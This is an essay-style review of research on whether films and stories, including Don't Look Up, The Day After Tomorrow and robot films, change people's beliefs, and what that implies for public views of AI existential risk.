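*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) provides the best overall estimate. It combines 63 randomised comparisons in which some people watched or heard a drama and others received nothing or an unrelated message. Of these, 28 were about health and 22 were about prejudice towards groups such as migrants. The effects are in standard deviations.

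| Outcome | Average effect | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 0.08 to 0.55 |
| Intentions | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Behaviour | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.41 |
| Issue priority | 0.16 | −0.13 to 0.46 |
| Perceived social norms | 0.06 | −0.19 to 0.30 |

An effect of 0.3 standard deviations would move an average person above about 62 percent of those who had not seen the drama. An earlier meta-analysis of stories in general, Braddock and Dillard's *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (2016), found a similar effect on beliefs, with a correlation of 0.17, or roughly 0.35 standard deviations. Researchers have hardly tested effects on issue priority, the outcome on which AI risk lags furthest. The estimate comes from only four studies, and the true effect could be zero.

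Ordinary viewing probably has less effect than these averages suggest. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.32 in laboratories but only 0.11 in the field, where people watch or listen in more natural conditions, and the true field effect could be zero. Works made mainly to entertain had about as much effect as those made to educate, which is encouraging for commercial films like McKay's.

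Stories have only a small advantage over plain arguments, if they have one at all. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) examined 14 studies that followed people over time and found that stories beat non-narrative messages by 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 later. It found no clear advantage for beliefs at either point. Absorption in the story explained only about 0.01 of the early advantage, although few studies had measured it. This fits poorly with transportation theory, in which absorption is the main reason stories persuade.

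Statistics may do better than stories at changing what people think is true. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude*, a meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, and stories more on intentions. But *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025) found that stories reliably increased risk perception, while the effect of statistics depended more on circumstances. In *The persuasive effects of narratives*, Ma and Nan (2025) looked at 30 reviews and also found mixed results for stories compared with statistics. A film's main advantage may be that people choose to watch it, since few would read a report about AI risk for pleasure.

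### Jokes, mockery and fear

Comedy can hold people's attention without changing their opinions. Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne (2007) proposed that humor has two opposing effects on persuasion. An audience that enjoys a joke listens closely and argues less, which should help persuasion, but it also treats the message as only a joke with no bearing on its real opinions, which is called message discounting. In their first study, 212 students read monologues by the comedian Bill Maher, and those who found them funnier argued less but discounted more. In the second, 204 students read funnier or more serious versions of material by Chris Rock. The funnier versions were no more persuasive at first, but they gained influence over the following week.

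Researchers call such a delayed gain a sleeper effect. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield (1949) first described it after finding that a wartime film changed some opinions among American soldiers more after nine weeks than after a few days. The usual explanation is that people remember a message for longer than they remember their reason for discounting it. Such gains are unusual. Rahmani and colleagues note that effects shrank in almost all the studies that measured them both early and late.

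When a television presenter asks the astronomers whether the comet could hit his ex-wife's house, viewers who laugh may dismiss the whole scene as comedy. The theory predicts that their beliefs will change little at first, and perhaps more a few weeks later if they remember the ignored scientists but forget the tone. They may not forget it, though, because the film is so well known as a comedy. Viewers who don't find the joke funny have less reason to discount the warning, but are more likely to argue with it. Biedermann is an extreme example of the danger of discounting, because he treats a confession of arson as a joke and doesn't have weeks to reconsider.

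Satire can also drive away the people it mocks. Brehm (1966) used the term reactance for the urge to resist when one feels pressed to change. Stories are supposed to avoid it because absorbed viewers don't notice the attempt to persuade them, but the point of Orlean's rallies, where her supporters wear red caps reading "Don't Look Up", is hard to miss. According to The Conversation's essay, people like Orlean's supporters would probably avoid the film, committed campaigners would change little, and people who were concerned but not yet alarmed would be the most likely to respond. In DW's *'Don't Look Up'* (2022), George Marshall, the founder of the British group Climate Outreach, said the parody of Donald Trump alienated some viewers. He thought a president more like Barack Obama would have shown that inaction was not confined to one party.

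Some viewers don't notice that satire is aimed at them. LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) showed people a clip of Stephen Colbert, a comedian who played a conservative commentator, and conservatives were more likely than liberals to think he meant what he said. Viewers who took him literally would not feel insulted, but they would miss the intended lesson. Mockery is especially risky when the subject is AI, because concern about AI currently crosses party lines, and a satire that blamed one party could make the issue partisan.

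A fear appeal is a message meant to change behaviour by showing a threat. In an experiment by Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), students read about the dangers of tetanus, and some also received a campus map and help planning a visit to the clinic. About 28 percent of those with a plan got vaccinated, compared with 3 percent of those without one. According to Witte's (1992) later theory of such results, frightened people who believe they can do something useful try to reduce the danger, whereas those who feel helpless try to reduce the fear, for example by denying the threat or not thinking about it.

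The evidence supports only a milder version of this theory. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined studies of more than 27,000 people and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. Messages that told people what they could do had about twice the effect of those that didn't (0.43 against 0.21). Messages without this advice still worked on average and did not backfire.

In *Don't Look Up*, nobody can do anything once the last mission fails. Viewers who already belong to a campaign might work harder in response, while those who know of no useful step might prefer to forget the film. Leonardo DiCaprio tried to supply some hope by tweeting that people could still stop the climate crisis, even though his character could not stop the comet. The climate researcher Edward Maibach told DW that he wanted films with characters who take action and succeed. Frisch's ending is less discouraging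 because Biedermann could simply have kept his matches. With AI, viewers would have to work out for themselves what the equivalent action is.

### Generalising from fictional evidence

A story may change beliefs for the worse. Yudkowsky argued this in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He complained that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He called it a fallacy to draw conclusions about the real world from made-up events.

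He begins with the bias towards outcomes that make a good story, quoting the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct without warning. That might be more likely than a heroic victory over robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Correcting for this bias is not enough, because a storyteller has to choose one outcome and fill in the details, while a forecaster can give probabilities to several.

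Each added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable, and people tend to miss the second effect. If a plot depends on 20 independent details, each with a 50 percent chance of coming true, the chance that all of them do is about one in a million. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people within a year, and asked another about such a flood caused by an earthquake in California. The second group gave the higher estimate, 3.1 percent against 2.2 percent, even though the first event includes the second. Yudkowsky argues that most of the work in forecasting is finding the few possibilities worth considering, and that starting with whether *The Matrix* will come true skips this work.

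Yudkowsky thought that viewers treat a film as though it were a historical case from another planet, in which building a clever AI led to nuclear war. He didn't think they mistake films for prophecies, since nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* series. He had caught himself treating fiction as history too. When someone cited a weak character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he protested that the man had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending somebody who had never existed.

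The same objection applies to people who fear AI and say they are living in *Don't Look Up*. Orlean ignores the comet because McKay wrote her that way, so her behaviour is not evidence of how governments treat warnings. Real governments sometimes do better. In 1987 they agreed to cut the chemicals damaging the ozone layer, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica.

A common worry is that films about AI teach people to expect malicious robots. Yudkowsky used the Borg, the part-human, part-machine villains of *Star Trek*, to explain how this could happen. After seeing a few Borg, viewers form a category, and when somebody mentions brain implants, they expect cold people in black who walk heavily. Similarly, people who have seen many murderous robots might look for hatred or glowing eyes and feel reassured by a polite assistant, though a system with the wrong goals could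 also be polite. They might also worry about a war between humans and machines, which assumes that humans would have time to fight. Availability and cultivation make these predictions plausible, but the average effects of cultivation are weak, which gives some reason to doubt that films alone would create such lasting expectations.

### "That is science fiction"

Films also give sceptics an easy way to dismiss the danger. When the film *Transcendence* came out in 2014, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warned in the *Independent* that it was tempting to treat highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction, and that doing so could be a historic mistake. Appearing in a story does not make a claim false. Jules Verne's 1865 novel about a journey to the Moon did not make a real one any less possible, and stories about AI taking over are not evidence for or against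 it happening.

A better version of the dismissal is that if people fear AI only because they have seen *The Terminator*, their fear reflects the film's influence and isn't evidence of danger. That is a good reason not to treat polls as independent evidence of risk. It doesn't answer the argument that badly specified goals could make AI dangerous, because that argument would be just as strong or weak if nobody had ever made a film about robots.

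Defenders of fiction reply that people can't weigh a possibility that has never occurred to them, and that a story can suggest one without being evidence for it. Wei Dai argued along these lines in *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight*, a 2010 response to Yudkowsky. Someone who watches Biedermann hand over the matches might wonder for the first time whether a government could knowingly help to create the danger it fears. They would then have to examine what governments do to find the answer.

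In probability theory, an observation is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that governments would ignore a clear warning about AI. If McKay would have made the same film either way, the estimate should stay at 20 percent. If he was, say, 1.1 times as likely to make it in a world where governments would ignore the warning, the estimate should rise to about 22 percent. Yudkowsky accepted that an author's choices deserve some weight if they reflect what the author really expects. McKay and Sirota had watched politicians respond to climate change for years, so their film reflects a little of that experience.

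But viewers may not distinguish between the two. The experiments on imagination suggest that picturing an event clearly can make it seem more likely, even without new evidence. That could correct the mistake of someone who had dismissed loss of control because they couldn't picture it, but it would worsen the mistake of someone who already expected killer robots.

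## Surveys of people who saw the films

Two surveys of Americans about *Don't Look Up*, both conducted in the first months after its release, produced results that seem to conflict. In one, the viewers most absorbed in the film held greener views than other viewers, whichever party they supported. In the other, Republicans who had watched the film were less willing than other Republicans to support action on climate change. Both surveys measured attitudes to climate change, so they are relevant to AI existential risk only by analogy.

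### Two results on Don't Look Up

*Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?* (Marshall and Lu, 2022) reported a national survey with over 2,700 responses, five weeks after Netflix began streaming the film. It came from Potential Energy, a marketing group that campaigns on climate change. Democrats who had watched the film were 1 percent more supportive of immediate government action on climate than those who hadn't, independents were 9 percent more supportive, and Republicans were 15 percent less supportive. Comparing viewers with non-viewers can't show that anyone's support changed, although Marshall and Lu write that viewers "became" more or less supportive.

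The figures are also less exact than they look. Suppose the survey reached 900 people from each group, of whom 300 had seen the film, and that the figures are percentage points. Chance alone could then move each gap by about seven points in either direction. The Democrats' 1 percent would fall within that range, the independents' 9 percent would fall just outside it, and only the Republican result would be clearly outside it.

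Merry and Payne, in *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, used a nationally representative survey of 2,045 people, conducted in April and May 2022, to compare viewers with non-viewers on concern about climate change, motivation to act and support for policies. They also measured how absorbed viewers were in the story. Their main result was that deeply engaged viewers held stronger pro-environmental attitudes, among Republicans as well as Democrats.

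Both results can be true, because one is about absorbed viewers and the other about all viewers. In a made-up example, 45 percent of Republicans who skipped the film support climate action. Of 100 Republicans who watched it, 20 were absorbed, and 12 of those support action. The other 80 were bored or annoyed, and 18 of them support it. Researchers who measured absorption would find 60 percent support among absorbed Republicans and about 23 percent among the other Republican viewers. Researchers who asked only who had watched would find 30 percent support among viewers, 15 points lower than among non-viewers.

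Campaigners deciding whether to promote a film need the figure for all viewers, because they can't limit the audience to people who will be absorbed by it.

### Who watches and who gets absorbed

Merry and Payne's result could easily arise because viewers' earlier beliefs affected how absorbed they were. Someone who already fears climate change may find the film gripping because it dramatises what they believe, while a sceptic may keep noticing the insults. In Green and Brock's experiment with the story of a stabbing, earlier beliefs did not predict absorption, but that story took no side in a political dispute. The pattern appeared in both parties, so the absorbed viewers can't simply have been Democrats. But the Republicans who enjoyed the film may have been those who already worried about the climate.

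The Potential Energy result is harder to explain this way. People tend to choose political films they expect to agree with. According to a Big Think column on climate films, very few Republicans went to *Fahrenheit 9/11*, Michael Moore's attack on George W. Bush, and *The Passion of the Christ* mostly drew people who were already religious. If *Don't Look Up* had attracted sympathetic Republicans, they should have been greener than other Republicans, but Marshall and Lu found the opposite. This is some evidence of a backlash, and it fits warnings that mocking a Trump-like president would alienate Trump's voters.

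But another kind of selection could also produce it. Netflix subscribers could watch the film at no extra charge, so people who follow politics closely may have been more likely to watch it to see what the argument was about, whether or not they expected to like it. Republicans who follow politics closely tend to be more sceptical about climate change than Republicans who don't. Republican viewers would then look more hostile than Republican non-viewers even if the film had changed nobody's views. Marshall and Lu separated their respondents by party but mention no adjustment for political interest, age or education. I think a backlash is plausible but unproven.

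### The Day After Tomorrow

Researchers had studied an earlier disaster film more thoroughly. In Roland Emmerich's *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down the Atlantic currents that keep Europe and eastern North America mild, and an ice age follows within days. As in much of *Don't Look Up*, the heroes are scientists and the villains are politicians. But the film is openly about climate change, so viewers didn't have to interpret an allegory.

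For *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Leiserowitz surveyed the American public a week before the film's release and again four weeks later, and did extra interviews with people who had seen it. He later recalled that 83 percent of moviegoers said they were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 percent of people who had not seen the film. Moviegoers were also more worried, more supportive of climate policy and more willing to say they would change their habits. These differences remained after he adjusted for demographic and political factors.

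He concluded that the film had changed its audience. The survey from before the release is little help in checking this, because only about a tenth of Americans saw the film. If the film changed nobody and merely drew people who were already concerned, about 73 percent of the country should have been concerned beforehand (a tenth of the public at 83 percent and the rest at 72). If it caused the entire gap, the earlier figure should have been 72 percent. An ordinary national poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, which is too large to distinguish between these possibilities. Even if the film did raise concern among its viewers by 11 points, national concern would rise by only about one point.

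Leiserowitz's best evidence is that moviegoers were more likely to believe that global warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or start a new ice age. These unusual ideas came straight from the plot, so seeing the film explains them better than general concern about the environment does. The result also suggests that viewers learn particular scenarios from disaster films, which is less useful when the scenario is wrong about the speed, as this one was. Viewers of a film about a robot uprising might similarly come away with a clearer idea of robot uprisings than of badly specified goals.

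For *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues approached cinemagoers in a foyer in Norwich, England, within days of the film's opening. There, 301 people filled in one questionnaire before the film and a nearly identical one straight after it. Three quarters had come because they liked the trailer, and only 5 percent because they were interested in climate or environmental films.

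Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. About 26 percent of people became more concerned, 61 percent did not change and 12 percent became less concerned. Concern about radioactive waste and species loss also rose, although the film is about neither. After watching, viewers thought it slightly less likely that they would experience climate change in their own lifetimes (5.32 on an eight-point scale, down from 5.55).

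Viewers became more worried but thought the events in the film less likely. Some participants later explained why. One said the film was completely unbelievable because the world can't freeze in a day. Another complained of not knowing "where the truth ended and Hollywood started". A film about AI could have the same two effects, making people more uneasy about the technology but also more inclined to dismiss a takeover as science fiction.

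Lowe and colleagues had no comparison group, and their participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The team tried to limit this by listing climate change among other problems, such as AIDS and terrorism, and by not mentioning that they worked for a climate research centre. The fall in perceived likelihood is perhaps the more trustworthy result, since participants trying to please environmental researchers would have rated the likelihood higher, not lower.

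### Whether the effects lasted

After the Norwich screening, 44 percent of viewers said they would try to do more about climate change. A month later, Lowe and colleagues met 11 of them in small groups and found that the sense of urgency had faded. One person was recycling more, but expected their concern to "fade away until the next thing triggers it". Eleven volunteers are too few for a reliable measurement, but the fading is more notable because people willing to spend an evening discussing the film were probably keener than average.

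Leiserowitz ran a third national survey four months after the release to look for lasting effects, but his later account doesn't separate its figures from those of the earlier one. He also reports that traffic to six websites about global warming was higher than usual from ten days before the release until 19 days after it. Some organisations launched their pages on opening day and missed the first week of interest.

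The best follow-up study is of *The Age of Stupid* (2009), which mixes documentary footage with a fictional frame. Pete Postlethwaite plays an old man in the ruined world of 2055 who asks why people didn't save themselves when they could. That makes it one of the most similar to *Don't Look Up* among the films researchers have studied. Howell (2011), in *Lights, camera … action?*, surveyed 241 people before and after screenings in Edinburgh and reached 162 of them again 10 to 14 weeks later.

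| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed just after | Agreed 10–14 weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I feel motivated to do something about climate change | 90% | 96% | 91% |
| I can do something to stop it getting worse | 86% | 94% | 88% |
| It's worth lobbying politicians about it | 89% | 91% | 83% |

The gains in motivation and in viewers' sense that they could help had disappeared by the last survey. There was little room for gains because this audience was already committed. Before the film, 82 percent were "very concerned" about climate change, and 62 percent had given money in the past year to a group that campaigned on it.

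Faith in lobbying ended up lower than it started. Howell suggests this was because newspapers had meanwhile exposed the expenses claims of British members of parliament. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of the fall the scandal explains.

Howell also asked people directly whether the film had made them more concerned, and 52 percent answered "a lot". But on the ordinary scale, the share who were "very concerned" rose only from 82 to 83 percent. Some of the people who answered "a lot" were presumably already at the top of that scale, so their ratings could not rise. Others may have liked the film and wanted to give it credit. Asking viewers how much a film affected them is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their beliefs before and after they see it.

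Some changes in behaviour may have outlasted the feelings. About 60 percent of those who answered the last questionnaire said the film had led to at least one thing they were doing, and 22 percent said it had led them to decide to take fewer holiday flights in the long term, or none. These figures are self-reported, and people don't always keep to decisions about future holidays. Howell notes that none of the studies of *The Day After Tomorrow* had checked whether viewers took any action.

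### The Day After in 1983

In principle, selection matters less when a large part of the country watches. On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that it drew about 100 million viewers, or 62 percent of the audience watching television at the time. Other estimates are nearer 80 million. The Cold War was in a tense period, and many people expected the film to turn the public against the arms race.

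*The Day After* does not seem to have transformed Americans' views of nuclear war or defence. *Before and after the day after* reports a telephone survey of random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some called before it and some after. The researchers also looked at messages to the White House, Congress, the network, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and found no new movement against nuclear weapons. The one surprise was that President Reagan gained support. Calling people within hours of the film kept other news from interfering, but the survey could measure only first reactions, not effects that took weeks to develop.

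Another team surveyed people before and after the broadcast and found that many reactions had changed across the whole sample, including among people who had not watched. Respondents rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower and felt less able to do anything about it. But they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film. The lack of a resulting movement suggests that few people acted on these intentions.

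If the publicity around a film also affects people who don't see it, comparing viewers with non-viewers will understate the film's influence, because the views of both groups have changed. Differences in who chooses to watch usually make the comparison overstate that influence, and the two errors may not cancel out. *Don't Look Up* caused weeks of argument in the press, so some of the non-viewers in the Potential Energy survey had probably absorbed its message, or at least criticism of it.

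### Fictional machines and views of AI

Surveys linking fiction to attitudes toward intelligent machines have mostly covered narrower topics than extinction. *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (Young and Carpenter, 2018) found that people who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome* (Sundar, Waddell and Jung, 2016) surveyed 379 older adults and found that those who remembered more robots from films and other media were less anxious about robots.

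These results are compatible, since a person can like the idea of a robot that helps with the shopping and still oppose armed robots. They count against the simple view that watching fictional machines makes people afraid of real ones. However, both are correlations, and people who enjoy technology probably watch more science fiction to begin with. Neither survey asked whether AI might cause human extinction, and opposition to killer robots is a bad proxy for that belief. Someone may want to ban such weapons because they kill the wrong people, but still consider an AI takeover absurd.

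Pollsters who already ask about AI and extinction could cheaply add a question about which films people have seen. This would provide another comparison of viewers and non-viewers, but people who chose to watch a film might already have differed from those who didn't. It would be more useful to survey a panel shortly before a big film about AI comes out and survey the same people again a few months later, whether or not they had seen it. Researchers could then compare how much viewers and non-viewers had changed, which would remove any difference in how worried they were at the start. Publicity reaching both groups would still be a problem.

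The accounts of how audiences responded to *The Fire Raisers*, including the first Zurich audience, come from theatres and critics, who describe the audience's mood but don't measure anyone's beliefs. A theatre could hand out questionnaires in the foyer, as the Norwich researchers did, though theatregoers are a narrower section of the public than people queuing for a disaster film.

Schools would be a better place to study the effect of *The Fire Raisers*, because teachers in German-speaking countries often assign the play and their pupils don't choose to read it. Comparing those classes with similar ones that read a different play would avoid much of the self-selection that weakens the film surveys. The questionnaire would have to introduce AI, preferably among several other dangers, so that pupils could not easily guess which one interested the researchers.

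## Experiments with films and stories

Researchers have run randomised experiments with fiction about robots, weapons and climate change. Randomisation avoids the selection effects in surveys of film audiences. None of these experiments seems to have given people a story in which AI causes extinction and then asked them how likely extinction is. The closest studies used reminders of films, still pictures or a film about a friendly robot.

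### Reminders of killer robots

Young and Carpenter's 2018 survey on films and autonomous weapons also contained an experiment, which they describe on the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. The experiment tested only whether reminding people of stories they already knew would change their answers about the weapons, since nobody watched anything as part of it.

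The reminder made no significant difference overall, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots". Carpenter had tested the label in an earlier survey, which she described on the blog Duck of Minerva. She asked 500 Americans about "autonomous weapons" and another 500 about "killer robots", and any difference was within the margin of error. Critics had accused campaigners of using the phrase to frighten people, while one of the blog's readers worried that it would make the issue sound silly. The phrase might frighten some people and sound silly to others, and the two effects could cancel out in the average.

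Keen science fiction fans were the exception. They were more opposed to the weapons than other people, and the reminder increased their opposition. This is the study's only evidence that fiction had an effect, and it is weak, because an effect found in one small group but not in the whole sample is often due to chance.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) came closer to the idea of an AI takeover. The researchers gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI and chose at random which pictures, if any, went with it. Some people saw film villains (a Terminator robot, the Skynet logo and Ultron, from an Avengers film). Others saw real household robots, the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, or no pictures. The researchers also randomly varied whether the definition said that AI could improve lives, that it "could spell the end of humanity", both or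 neither. Everyone then said whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it.

The pictures alone had no significant effect on support for AI. The study had around 500 people in each picture group, so it could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.18 standard deviations. People who read the hopeful sentence were 0.17 standard deviations more supportive than those who read the gloomy one, but neither group differed reliably from people who read no sentence.

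The pictures did have a slight effect in combination with the sentences. On a scale from 0 to 4, support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains with the gloomy sentence, and highest (2.70) among those who saw Alexa and Siri with the hopeful one. That gap is probably exaggerated, because these are the two extremes among 16 groups of about 120 people each, and chance would usually put about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest. Still, the result suggests that a picture of the Terminator has more influence when people are also told what to make of it. A film about a comet may likewise have little effect on beliefs about AI unless somebody tells viewers that the comet could stand for AI.

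Written scenarios have had clearer effects, though these were on how people judge AI's behaviour. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), people read about the conduct of one workplace assistant, either a chatbot or a human, and then answered questions about such assistants in general. As the paper's subtitle puts it, people judge "all AIs for the actions of one". A single memorable machine like HAL could therefore make people think worse of AI in general, without necessarily making them expect it to take over.

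### A whole film about a robot

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed people complete films and questioned them again later. They randomly assigned 56 students to one of two little-known films from 2012, which the students watched in groups of 5 to 18. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the control film, three journalists investigate a man who says he has invented a time machine. Both are science fiction films of about the same length, and the students found them equally absorbing, so the robot was the most relevant difference between the films.

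Students who had watched *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of how robots could help elderly people, by one point on a five-point scale at first and 0.97 points two weeks later. But they were not reliably more willing to use such a robot. Their willingness was 0.16 points higher at first and 0.12 points higher after two weeks, differences that chance could easily explain. The study was small and likely to detect only effects larger than about 0.75 standard deviations, so it may have missed a moderate change. Appel and colleagues also suggest that a clearer idea of the robot could have put some students off.

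The students remembered what the technology was for, but their intentions hardly changed. This resembles what Leiserowitz found with *The Day After Tomorrow*, whose viewers picked up its unusual ideas about ocean currents. A film about AI escaping control might similarly leave viewers with a lasting picture of how it could happen without making them support a law to prevent it. *Robot and Frank* can't settle this because its robot is kind. Appel and colleagues accept that a story about dangerous technology might have produced more negative responses.

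Stories can also make people more comfortable with machines. For *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), Mara and Appel had 75 people meet Telenoid, a humanlike robot, after reading a short story about it, a factual leaflet or nothing. According to a summary on the blog OnFiction, those who read the story found the robot less eerie and more appealing than the others did. Whether fiction makes people more or less comfortable with machines seems to depend on the story.

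### Climate stories and how long their effects last

Experiments with climate fiction have measured beliefs about a real danger, and Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues published the first in 2020. Weber (2024), in *Does Climate Fiction (and Filmmaking) Work?*, reports that they recruited more than 2,000 Americans and divided them into three groups. One group read Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment", in which a sceptical businessman and a climate scientist talk about global warming on a plane while another passenger has a heart attack. The second read Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter", set in a future American Southwest ravaged by climate change. The control group read a David Foster Wallace story with no environmental theme.

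Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test* reports that readers of the climate stories became more worried about global warming and more likely to expect it to harm them personally. Schneider-Mayerson's own article in Literary Hub, *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, adds that they expected more droughts, poverty and refugees, and gave the problem a higher priority. He describes the effects as small to medium. The realistic story and the dystopian one worked about equally well.

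The increase in priority is the result most relevant to AI, but the participants all already took climate change somewhat seriously, belonging to the groups that pollsters call "Concerned" and "Cautious". The study therefore provides little evidence about people who reject the danger or are already alarmed by it.

A month later, the effects were no longer statistically significant. The study may have missed a small remaining effect, but the result is consistent with the fading that Lowe and Howell found among cinema audiences. Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues expect novels to have longer-lasting effects than short stories, and they think people need to encounter a message repeatedly, from different sources, for it to have a lasting effect.

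*Climate Fiction, Real Impact* reports a randomised trial with 1,014 people, using an episode about climate change from *Madam Secretary*, an American television drama about a secretary of state. The researchers measured beliefs and attitudes, including support for government action, before the episode, immediately afterwards, after 3 to 5 days and after 7 to 10 days. The episode made people's views more pro-environmental. These effects then tended to shrink, but many were still detectable at the last survey. A single story may thus influence people for a week or more but have little effect after a month, although the two experiments used different media and questions.

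Neither experiment tested a satire. Film can affect support for policies in other areas. In a 2024 experiment, according to the magazine Frontline, a docudrama about freeing a wrongly convicted man from death row increased support for reforming American criminal justice. Unlike *Don't Look Up*, that film dealt directly with the system in question.

Stories may also produce political attitudes that their makers don't want. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, found in three experiments that dystopian stories increased support for radical and even violent political action. If a film about ignored warnings convinced people that ordinary politics could never control AI, some might turn to sabotage instead of supporting regulation. A questionnaire that measured only support for regulation would not detect that shift towards sabotage.

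### Feeling close to a danger and wanting action

The largest recent experiments distinguish how close a danger feels from what people want done about it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AI to help people write stories about their own lives in an imagined future. Participants first answered questions about their circumstances. The system then wrote an opening, for example one in which the participant needs a specialist but has to wait 14 months because the government has cut training grants. Participants continued the story and could accept or reject the system's suggestions.

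Ashkinaze and colleagues ran one experiment on science funding with 1,007 people and another on cyberattacks against satellites with 894. They compared the personal stories with an expert-written story on the same subject and with stories written using the same system about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the advantage of the personal stories in standard deviations.

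| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The stories made both dangers feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed attitudes to satellite policy much more than attitudes to science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security divides people less than science funding does. Part of the difference could come from the questions, because the researchers replaced two policy questions with seven that were more sensitive in the satellite experiment. People who knew little about a subject tended to change more. On science funding, the policy attitudes of those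 who knew more hardly changed.

It is hard to say which subject AI risk resembles more. Concern about AI crosses party lines, as concern about satellite security probably does, but most Americans have already heard a lot about AI and formed opinions. A personal story about losing control of AI might therefore make the danger feel much closer but change policy views only a little.

The results also cast some doubt on the idea that stories persuade mainly through absorption. In the combined data, the personal stories seemed to change attitudes mostly by making the issue feel relevant to people's own lives, and absorption contributed little beyond that. This evidence is only correlational, because people were randomly assigned to write the stories but not to find the issue relevant or to feel absorbed. If relevance does matter more, even a gripping film about a comet could do little to change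 attitudes to AI, because nothing in it would make AI feel relevant to viewers' own lives.

### Science fiction science

Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, instead put people in imagined futures to try to predict, before a technology exists, how they will behave with it. They place participants in a simulation of the technology, randomly vary its features or the rules around it, and record what the participants think and do. They see this as a way out of the familiar problem that a technology is easiest to regulate when people know least about its effects.

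Their main example is their own research on driverless cars, which began before such cars carried paying passengers. They asked people whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and one project, the Moral Machine, collected over 40 million decisions from around the world. People thought cars should save as many lives as possible, but as buyers they preferred a car that would protect its passengers. In other studies, people played games in which they and a software agent could both gain by cooperating. They cooperated less with a benevolent machine than with another human, because they considered it acceptable to exploit a machine.

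The method is limited because participants may be bad at predicting how they would feel in an unfamiliar world, and that world may never arrive. Rahwan and colleagues hope their findings will become more accurate as the technology spreads, whereas the findings of ordinary experiments tend to become less accurate as society changes.

Science fiction science tests how people respond to an imagined future, not whether science fiction persuades them. Every participant can enter the imagined future, and researchers randomly assign what it is like. In a persuasion experiment, researchers instead randomly assign who sees or reads the story, then ask everyone about the real world, for example how likely AI is to cause extinction. A science fiction science experiment could find that people readily obey a robot manager, but this wouldn't show whether *The Terminator* had made them more afraid of AI.

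The method could, however, test the behaviour that *Don't Look Up* depicts. Researchers could ask people to play ministers in a country whose scientists warn that a profitable AI system may escape control. They would randomly vary how likely the scientists think this is, whether the scientists agree with one another, and whether an election is near. If an approaching election made players delay, that would be modest evidence that real ministers might behave like President Orlean.

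### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have tested whether a satire about ignored warnings changes beliefs about AI. A good test would randomly assign people to watch one of three films of similar length and quality. The first would be a satire in which a society ignores a warning, and the second would be a documentary that explains the same failures by politicians, journalists and companies without jokes or invented characters. The third would be a comedy with an equally obvious message about something unrelated, such as gambling, to control for demand effects.

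Comparing the satire with the unrelated comedy would show whether the satire has any effect, and comparing it with the documentary would show whether it works better than facts. Nabi and colleagues compared funnier and more serious versions of the same short text, but removing the jokes from a feature film would make it a different and probably worse film. Because the documentary would differ from the satire in both humour and plot, the experiment couldn't show which of the two mattered.

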